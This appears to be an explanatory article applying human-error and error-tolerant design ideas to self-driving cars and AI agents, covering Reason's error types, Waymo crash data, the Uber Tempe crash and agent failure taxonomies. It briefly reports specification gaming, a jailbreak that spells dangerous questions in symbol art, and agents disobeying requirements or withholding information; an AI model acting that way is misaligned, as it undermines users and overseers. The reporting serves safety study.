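# Applying human-error design principles when an AI system is the operator

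## What is error-tolerant design, and what does it assume about the operator?

Error-tolerant design is the practice of building equipment, workplaces and procedures on the expectation that operators will make errors, so that those errors do little harm. The operator is whoever or whatever directly carries out the task, such as a driver or a pilot. The practice developed in aviation and nuclear power in the decades after the Second World War, and hospitals, road authorities and software companies later adopted it.

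Some of the founding cases of error-tolerant design come from wartime cockpits. American pilots who had just landed sometimes raised the landing gear when they meant to raise the flaps, because the two levers felt alike and sat close together. Engineers fixed the problem by giving the levers knobs of different shapes. *Perspectives on Human Error* concludes from its own cockpit cases that changing the displays and controls changed how well pilots flew, while concluding that pilots err did not help.

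For most of this history the operator was a person. Self-driving cars and AI agents (programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) now do some of the work of drivers and clerks, and they make errors too. Whether the old methods can handle those errors depends on what the methods assume about the operator. Their inventors seldom stated those assumptions, since every operator they knew was human.

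### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The standard vocabulary for error comes from *Human Error*, a 1990 book by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activity that fails to reach its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. The University of New Mexico's teaching materials, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, quote the definition in full. Errors include slips, where the plan was right but the action went wrong; lapses, where the operator forgot a step; and mistakes, where the action went as planned but the plan was wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to harm, so it is not an error under this definition.

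| Type | Driving | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A driver means to brake and presses the accelerator. | An administrator means to archive a customer's record and clicks "delete", the next button along. |
| Lapse | A driver sets off at dusk and forgets to switch on the headlights. | An engineer plans to back up a database before changing it, takes a phone call, and makes the change with no backup. |
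| Mistake | A driver judges that there is time to turn across the traffic, and turns smoothly into the path of a car that was coming faster than it looked. | An engineer decides that a folder holds only old test data and deletes it, as intended. It held the live accounts. |
| Violation | A driver who is late for work does 45 in a 30 zone. | A developer puts a small fix on the live website without the review that the company requires. |

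Reason further divided mistakes into those where someone applies a familiar rule to a situation it does not fit, and those where the person has no rule to apply and reasons badly from scratch. Reason's scheme is still in use. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) builds it into software meant to help machines interpret the people they work beside, on the grounds that a machine should respond differently to a fumble than to a deliberate shortcut.

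The distinction between slips and mistakes matters most for catching errors. After a slip, the operator can often see that what happened doesn't match what they meant to do, as when a car surges instead of slowing. After a mistake there is no such mismatch, at least for a while. Reason therefore thought mistakes were much harder to detect, according to *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's memoir. Mistakes also lead to further errors. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) point out that someone who has misread the situation will both leave out the right actions and carry out wrong ones that would have suited the situation as they saw it. They compare this to a common-cause failure, in which several things fail for one shared reason.

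The UK's Health and Safety Executive, whose scheme closely follows Reason's, says that even experienced, well-trained people make slips, lapses and mistakes. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies that scheme to 55 South Korean chemical accidents from 2010 to 2017 and classifies 41 as involving human failure of some kind.

### The person approach and the system approach

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a *BMJ* article, describes two approaches to explaining accidents. Under the person approach, the investigation stops at the operator's error and attributes it to faults such as forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation. The remedies are warning posters, extra procedures, discipline, retraining and the threat of a lawsuit. Under the system approach, investigators go on to examine the conditions in which the operator worked. They assume that people make mistakes, treat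 the error as a consequence of earlier causes, and ask why the defences failed.

Blaming the individual, as the person approach does, leaves the factors that contributed to an error in place, so the error is likely to recur. The same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people, so removing one person does not prevent the next from making a similar one. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), a report on errors in American hospitals, makes the same argument. Most unsafe acts are not egregious, and Reason cites an estimate that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. Because some are egregious, he wants organisations to agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy conduct. He also acknowledges the appeal of the person approach: blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, suits managers who would like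 to keep the institution out of the matter, and is legally convenient.

An episode from 1796 illustrates both approaches. The British astronomer Maskelyne fired an assistant, Kinnebrook, whose observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied such discrepancies and found that observers in general differed widely. The method of the day required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw through a telescope, which people do differently. In Woods and colleagues' account, better instruments and a different task eventually solved the problem.

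How much blame falls on the operator also depends on what the analyst counts. The US road safety agency has attributed 94% of crashes to drivers. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that others have restated this as "94% of serious accidents are caused by human error". The survey behind the figure generally recorded the last failure before the crash, which is nearly always something the driver did. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) reports an industry analysis that instead traced 180 events at nuclear plants to 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8% of those causes. People were responsible for at least 92%, but mostly people in design, maintenance, planning and management. Roads and nuclear plants are very different, so the two figures do not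 measure the same thing, but much of the gap probably comes from counting the last failure in one case and root causes in the other.

### Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese picture

Reason calls a weakness that those designers and managers leave in a system a latent condition. It lies unnoticed until it helps to cause an accident. Some latent conditions make errors more likely, as when a ward has too few nurses or a control panel is confusing. Others are gaps in the defences themselves, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. The decisions that produce them need not have been bad. The booster rockets of the space shuttle *Challenger* had a vulnerable seal well before the decision to launch in cold weather in January 1986 led to its failure. The crew of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* failed to close its bow doors before leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, but they were also overworked, short-handed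 and under pressure from management to meet a tight schedule at Dover.

The Swiss cheese model illustrates these ideas. A hazardous system has many layers of defence, such as physical barriers, automatic shutdowns, procedures and alert people. Each layer is like a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. Some holes come from active failures, which are operators' slips, mistakes and violations, and these holes tend to be short-lived. The others come from latent conditions and can last for years. Since latent conditions exist before any accident, a safety team can look for them in advance, whereas the particular error an operator will make next is almost impossible to predict.

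Reason acknowledged a weakness in this early on, describing the underlying metaphor in 1990 as "far from being a workable theory". It would be of little use if investigators could recognise latent conditions only after the accident that exposed them. Woods and colleagues give a reason to worry about this. People who know that a decision ended badly judge it more harshly than people who do not, even after a warning about the effect. An investigator who looks for a flawed management decision will usually find one. The model is best read as a guide to where to look, but it does not provide a way to calculate risk.

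### Prevent, absorb, reveal, reverse

The system approach gives design a different aim, which is to control the effects of errors. *Coping with human errors through system design* (Rasmussen and Vicente, 1989) argues that better training or a perfect interface cannot remove errors. Many errors come from the same mental habits and trial-and-error learning that make people competent. Woods and colleagues define error tolerance using the recovery interval, the time between an error and the resulting harm, during which someone can still put things right. A system tolerates errors to the extent that this interval is long and actions are reversible. In practice, designers can make a system more tolerant in four ways.

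Designers can prevent the error. The strongest means is a forcing function, a constraint that makes a wrong action impossible or stops it from going through. For example, many cars with automatic gearboxes will not start unless the lever is in park or neutral. Lecture notes from the Utah School of Computing (2005) give the examples of child-proof medicine bottles and military decisions that need two authorised people. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Don Norman, the cognitive scientist who popularised these ideas among product designers, sorts forcing functions into three kinds. Interlocks enforce an order of steps, such as a microwave oven cutting out when the door opens. Lock-ins keep someone from stopping too early, and lock-outs keep someone away from a danger. A forcing function can only block a wrong action that the designer knew about in advance.

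Designers can absorb the error, so that it does little damage when it happens. A crash barrier does this, and so does a forgiving roadside, where engineers have cleared away trees, flattened the slopes and fitted signposts that break off on impact. Absorbing errors has a great advantage over preventing them because nobody needs to foresee them. A barrier holds the car whether the driver was asleep, drunk or reading a text message.

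Error-tolerant designs can reveal an error while there is still time to act. In one incident that Woods and colleagues describe, a crew made a mode error, giving an instruction that had a different effect than they intended because the aircraft's computer was in another mode. The aircraft descended unexpectedly fast, but the ground-proximity alarm sounded, and the crew climbed away and tried again. A similar error seems to have contributed to the airliner crash near Strasbourg in January 1992, on an aircraft that had no such alarm. Designs that hide information make errors harder to catch. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its computer display gave staff too little information to detect what was happening.

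Designers can also make errors reversible, as a pencil eraser and the undo command do. Some actions have no undo, and a lecture on design at George Mason University gives the Send button in an email program as an example. Several email services have since begun holding each message for a few seconds before sending it, so the user has time to cancel.

In 1985, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen linked recovery from an error to whether the operator can observe the unwanted effect as it emerges and whether the operator can reverse it. Either one is of little use without the other. An undo command doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed the deletion, and an alarm doesn't help if it sounds when the accident can no longer be prevented.

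Governments have applied error-tolerant design most fully to roads. Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term aim of eliminating traffic deaths and serious injuries. Other countries have adopted the same principles under the name Safe System, and the US Department of Transportation did so in 2022. Both assume that people will make errors and that their bodies can withstand only so much force, so those who design and run the roads share responsibility for keeping the force of a crash survivable. A barrier between opposing lanes prevents most head-on collisions. Where cars mix with pedestrians, a 30 km/h limit means that most people who are hit survive, whether the driver or the pedestrian made the error. Rumble strips wake a drifting driver, and a wide paved shoulder gives that driver room to steer back. Because a crash can't be undone, the last element is fast emergency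 care.

### When the operator is an AI

Driving has an agreed standard for when the machine counts as the operator. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels of automation. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives and must supervise any help the system gives. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving while it is switched on, at least under stated conditions. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over within seconds when the system requests it, so a human remains the final safeguard.

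At Level 4 that person is no longer needed. The ADS does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and hours it is designed for). If something breaks or it reaches the edge of that domain, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without human help. In one of the standard's examples, a car with a fault switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. Anyone inside is a passenger and may be asleep. A remote assistant may give a driverless vehicle information or advice, but does not drive it. Level 5 is the same, except that the system can drive anywhere and at any time that a typically skilled human driver could. Driverless taxis are Level 4, and in principle so are the airport shuttles that have run on closed tracks for decades.

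SAE International's levels of driving automation describe how the work of driving is divided, not how well anyone does it. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver under SAE's definitions, and by the same logic a Level 4 car that drives badly is still at Level 4. The level does determine who has to deal with an error, and at Levels 4 and 5 no human in the car has that job.

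AI agents have no equally settled scale. Someone gives an agent a goal, such as sorting out a month of invoices. The language model at its core chooses a step, calls a tool to carry it out (opening a file, running a command, sending a message), reads the result and chooses the next step. These are real actions, so an agent with access to a mailbox can send email. If a person approves every step, the arrangement resembles Level 2. If the agent works for hours and a person sees only the finished job, the agent is the operator in the full sense.

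### What the human toolkit takes for granted

Behind barriers, alarms and undo buttons stand six assumptions about whoever is doing the work. Several are only roughly true even of people.

1. Errors are familiar and predictable. Woods and colleagues call errors "regular and predictable consequences of a variety of factors", and that regularity is what lets a designer know which two levers a tired pilot will confuse. Rasmussen wrote that people are not simple input-output devices but creatures who choose goals and look for the information they need. Designers are such creatures too, which gives them a head start in guessing how others will go wrong.

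2. Operators err independently. One driver's glance at a phone does not make the next driver look away. The Swiss cheese picture depends on something similar, since layers add protection only if a hole in one does not come with a hole in the next. When Woods and colleagues drew together studies of real and simulated nuclear emergencies, they found that mistaken readings of the situation came to light mainly through other crew members, who brought a fresh point of view. Independence is never complete, because a badly designed junction will catch many drivers in the same way.

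3. Operators are not working around the safeguards. People do break this one. The operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another, and Reason found that a significant number of accidents in complex systems began with operators disabling defences, knowingly or not, for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. But the usual human workaround is a shortcut taken under pressure, and a designer can often cure it by making the safe way the easy way. Specification gaming, in which a machine satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that its designers did not want, may need a different cure.

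4. Operators cannot be rebuilt. "We cannot change the human condition", Reason wrote, and the system approach follows from that: if the operator is fixed, the conditions have to change. Training helps people, within limits that Rasmussen and Vicente thought no programme would remove.

5. Operators usually notice their errors and want to repair them. Rasmussen observed that incident reports count only the errors that nobody caught in time, so the published rates leave out a great deal of quiet correction. Dekker (2025), in *The ironies of human factors*, goes further and argues that few of the common remedies, including training, procedures and automation, would work at all without people's ability to adapt. Bainbridge (1983), whose paper on the ironies of automation Dekker takes as a model, had warned that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Somebody on the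 spot has to make up for those as well.

6. Operators are legally distinct from the maker of the machine. When a driver runs a red light, the claim goes against the driver; when the brakes fail through a defect, it goes against the manufacturer. SAE International states that the roles it assigns are technical and not legal, so calling an ADS the operator leaves open who answers for it.

The next sections test each of these assumptions, starting with whether a self-driving car fails in ways a road designer would recognise.

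## How do the crashes of self-driving cars differ from those of human drivers?

Driverless cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where researchers can compare them, and their mix of crash types is different. Nearly all the evidence on crash rates is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because its competitors publish little or nothing about how many miles their cars drive.

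### How often they crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has independently compared the crash rates of driverless Waymos and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that the Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The restriction was needed because, during the study period of July 2021 to December 2024, federal rules made companies report almost any contact between an automated car and something else, whereas people fail to report more than half of their crashes. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the doors. Including doubtful cases, 22% of the crashes met this standard.

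The human crash rate is the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, divided by government estimates of the miles people drove there. The comparison excludes freeways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use. Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Austin was the only city where Waymo's rate was higher, by 3%, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

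Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, 82% fewer involving any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal reports, but Waymo chose how to build the human benchmark. The benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the any-injury figure, it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report.

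The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, for a wider area that includes Oakland and with no adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars have about 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the company's benchmark and 76% fewer on Teoh and colleagues', but the size of the advantage is still quite uncertain.

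Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. In its simulations, Waymo also compares its cars with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The published rates therefore show that Waymos crash less often than the average driver, which is easier to achieve than crashing less often than a sober and attentive one.

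The injury figures are harder to interpret because about half the Waymos in the 64 crashes the institute studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen about as much as crashes that cause injuries.

### Which crashes are missing

Crash rates don't show what kinds of crashes occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company that files federal reports. Jang collected 828 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compared the 576 that had no driver on board with a nationally representative sample of crashes recorded by American police. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the company's description of each crash and sorted it into the categories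 used in the police sample. Jang ran the comparison under several definitions of a serious crash, some based on injuries, airbags and towing and others on a reasonable-person test, and claimed a difference only if it held under all of them.

Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, such as a car leaving the road and hitting a tree, the driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. If 20 in every 100 human crashes were of this type, between 4 and 11 in every 100 driverless crashes would be. For turn-across-path crashes, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46.

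A type of crash can make up a smaller share of all crashes because it has become rarer or because other types have become more common. Waymo's mileage makes it possible to tell which happened, at least for its own cars. The table compares their injury crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count |
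|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Intersection and single-vehicle crashes have almost disappeared among Waymo's cars, but front-to-rear crashes have fallen by only about half. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes.

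Jang's study relied on a language model to sort crashes by type, a weak point because the model matched the coded fields in the federal reports only 74% of the time. This does little to weaken the single-vehicle finding, because the model put too many crashes in that category and correcting for its errors makes the difference larger. The finding on turns across traffic is less firm. Jang had no equivalent check for it, though the model would have had to miss more than half of those crashes to produce the gap by itself, which seems unlikely. When Jang instead counted every crash in which a vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, without using the model, the result did not always rule out parity with human drivers.

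Jang also found that an apparent excess of serious reversing crashes among driverless cars came from how serious crashes were defined. When Jang counted any crash that ended with a tow as serious, these crashes seemed ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. But companies tow any driverless car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

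### Who runs into whom

To get around the lack of mileage data, Jang studied rear-end crashes with a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that how often a group of cars is hit from behind depends mostly on how much the group drives, so the number of times it is hit can stand in for its mileage. The number of times the group's cars hit someone else, divided by the number of times they are hit, measures how prone the group is to causing rear-end crashes. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1 because every such crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck.

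Driverless cars ran into someone else about once for every eight times another driver ran into them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Jang based this figure on the coded points of contact in the crash reports rather than the written descriptions, because the companies write the descriptions themselves.

The method fails if driverless cars provoke the crashes in which they are hit. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason gives the driver behind little chance to stop, and each resulting crash would make the ratio look better. Jang found that driverless cars were not unusually likely to be standing still when hit from behind, but this is weak evidence that they don't provoke crashes, since a car that has just braked hard may still be moving. Crash rates per mile are a better test. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo was rear-ended,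 a rate 40% below that of human drivers, although with so few crashes the true difference could be zero. Waymos ran into the car in front only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. If odd braking does cause crashes, it has probably not caused enough to cancel out the benefit.

### Causes that go and causes that arrive

Crash types describe how vehicles collided, so the causes have to be partly inferred. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a similar list in testimony to the Senate. Drink, fatigue and distraction can easily explain why a car drifts off an empty road or fails to stop for a queue, which driverless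 cars seldom do. Waymo's cars also avoid many violations because they are designed to obey the speed limit. A driver who misjudges a gap and turns across traffic is making a mistake in Reason's sense. Driverless cars have fewer of these crashes too, probably because their radar and laser sensors measure the distance and speed of an oncoming car, which people have to judge by eye.

In 2020 the institute analysed 5,000 crashes and concluded that self-driving cars would probably prevent only about a third of them, those caused by errors of perception or by a driver's incapacity. An industry group put the figure at 72%, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). The 68% that the institute has now measured is closer to the industry's figure, but it covers one company on selected streets, whereas the forecast concerned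 American crashes in general. The forecast also came with a condition, as one of the institute's researchers, quoted in Automotive Fleet, warned that designers would have to put safety ahead of riders' preferences. For example, a robotaxi that sped up whenever its passenger was late would commit the same violation as a human driver who speeds.

Self-driving cars also introduce their own causes of crashes. Some involve situations their designers did not prepare for. For example, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Others may involve signals that any local driver would know, as when a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was loading children, an incident listed in NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

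Many driverless crashes resemble those of human drivers, though. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators opened an investigation, described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car was cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time, a question investigators would also ask about a human driver.

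### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph as she walked a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system was driving, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, and shows a machine error in unusual detail.

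The sensors worked, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then had to predict where she would go. It classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then combined a typical goal for that class, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, with the object's earlier positions.

Two design features kept Uber's software from predicting the woman's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, as if it had just appeared. The software also treated anything classed as "other" as standing still. Uber's engineers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classed the woman as a pedestrian.

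| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
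| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human took over. It did not alert the human when this delay began. When the second ended, the car could not avoid the woman within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

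People also misidentify shapes in the dark, but a driver who takes a shape for a car and then decides it is a bicycle still remembers that it has been crossing the road. The woman was also visible. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car towards a stand-in under the same lighting and saw the figure from 637 feet. The officer had an easier task, driving at 5 mph and knowing what to look for, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

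The employee in the driver's seat had a television show streaming on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

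Much of this fits the system approach well. Designers and managers had left several latent conditions, and the last defence was a distracted person. The flaw in the tracking software is unfamiliar, and no study of human drivers would have led anyone to look for it.

### Can a low total hide strange errors?

A crash rate 68% below the human rate is a net figure that combines the human crashes avoided with any new crashes that only a machine would have. A reader could reasonably worry that these new crashes are increasing unnoticed.

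Teoh and colleagues' data can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often Waymo's cars crash because of errors that no human would make. They judged that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Even if such errors caused all 10, that is one crash in every 5 million miles, a distance over which human drivers are involved in about 20 crashes, whoever is to blame. This limit is only rough, because the researchers had to rely on the companies' descriptions and because an odd manoeuvre can help cause a crash without being its main cause. Still, strange errors would have to be far more common than this to cancel the gain in safety.

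The worry is better founded for deaths. At the human rate in the same data, drivers would be involved in roughly one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in that period means little. Waymo still does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Uber's record before Tempe shows how little a history of minor crashes can reveal. From September 2016 until the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. This is the same reassuring pattern that Jang found, but it gave no hint of how the software would respond to a woman walking a bicycle. Tempe would not stand out in a table of crash types either, because it would appear as a car hitting a pedestrian at night.

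A good safety record may also not carry over to the next version of the software. Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that the population of human drivers changes slowly, while each software release can change the risk suddenly.

The counterargument is that total harm is what counts, because a familiar kind of error hurts its victims as much as an unfamiliar one. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. That record included 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which releasing a system only slightly better than human drivers prevented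 more harm than waiting years for a much better one. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as long as the early system is better than human drivers.

Total harm also depends on how much robotaxis drive, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

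Total harm is the right test of whether these cars should be on the road, but it is much less help in deciding what to repair, because that depends on how each crash happened. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The median beside the crash site had a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs told people not to cross there, and the city replaced it with rocks. The rocks discourage people from crossing there whether a human or a computer is driving, while Uber's repair works only in cars that run its software.

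## Are the mistakes of AI agents like human slips and mistakes?

An AI agent can type the right figure into the wrong cell, forget part of its instructions, or act on a false belief. These errors resemble a human slip, lapse and mistake, respectively. For a designer, it matters more whether an agent makes an error every time it does a task or only occasionally, because repeating the task exposes only the occasional errors.

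### Scattered and confident

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that people have learned from experience to predict where others will make mistakes. Human errors cluster at the edge of what a person knows, so someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong. Errors become more common when people are tired or distracted. People also tend to signal when they are likely to be wrong, as when someone who is bad at calculus says "I don't know". These patterns are reliable enough to design safeguards around. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery.

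In their account, language models' errors lack these features. A model might be as likely to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. If that is true, error-tolerant design can no longer rely on errors being familiar and predictable, and a designer does not know where to put the barrier.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI models have some human-like quirks. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can change people's answers in opinion polls, and some models overlook material in the middle of a long document. Other weaknesses have no human counterpart. For example, one research group got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling them out in pictures made of typed symbols.

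### How well the contrast holds up

AI errors cluster by subject, at least in older models. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the 49 skills they require and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, compared with about 2% for an average skill. The older GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. In a user study, people who learned such patterns became better at anticipating when the model would fail. But the patterns are hard to find, and automatic methods had mixed success even when the researchers already knew which patterns were there.

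Some AI errors also look a lot like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios and asked which of two endings was more likely. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the correct answer is that the painting is still north. People did worse on such questions than on the same questions about a distant city, although the reasoning is identical. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, had trouble with mostly the same types of scenario (correlation of 0.89).

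The strongest models tested answered less like people. GPT-5.2 scored 87% on these scenarios and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, while people averaged 71%. If this trend continues, the agents that do the most work will also make the errors that people find hardest to predict.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied the causes of wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they took a short program that encodes the correct rule and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer the person or model gave.

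About half of the wrong answers from both people and models were near misses of this kind. The wrong rules tended to be simpler than the right ones and to fit only some of the examples. One program that matched a human answer picked the rightmost object, which worked for the first two examples but failed on the third. The true rule picks the least common object. This resembles Reason's description of a mistake, in which someone applies a rule to a situation it does not fit. The other half of the errors had no such explanation, even though the researchers had already set aside human answers that looked like procedural errors.

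The claim that model errors are scattered is therefore too strong, but the claim that they come without warning has held up better. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found that most failures were silent, meaning the run finished without an error message but the result was wrong. The typical failures also differed between underlying models, so a designer who has learned how one model fails may have to start again with the next. People are not always aware of their errors either. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave 70 other people a second try at questions they had missed, the participants tended to repeat their errors, and some defended them.

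### Reason's categories and agent transcripts

Researchers have also built error schemes directly from transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. The most widely used is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators studied runs of seven systems in which several agents cooperate, and the researchers identified 14 types of failure. They then measured how common each type was across 1,642 runs, which used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation.

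Reason's definitions fit many of Cemri and colleagues' categories, although they do not use his. The percentages below are their figures for each category's share of all failures. The matching is approximate, and another reader might classify several entries differently.

| Closest human type | Types of agent failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Acting differently from its own stated reasoning (13.2%) | 13% |
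| Lapse | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); drifting off the task (7.4%); losing earlier conversation (2.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%) | 28% |
| Mistake | Checking the work wrongly (9.1%); going ahead on an unclear request without asking (6.8%); stopping too early (6.2%) | 22% |
| No clear match | Not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); stepping outside an assigned role (1.5%); withholding information from another agent (0.85%) | 37% |

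More than a third of the failures have no clear match. An agent that does not stop when it should may have poor instructions, a latent condition left by the designer. Even repeating a finished step, the most common type of failure, may not be an error. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of its runs, whether they succeeded or failed. Some repetition may just be how an agent explores a problem.

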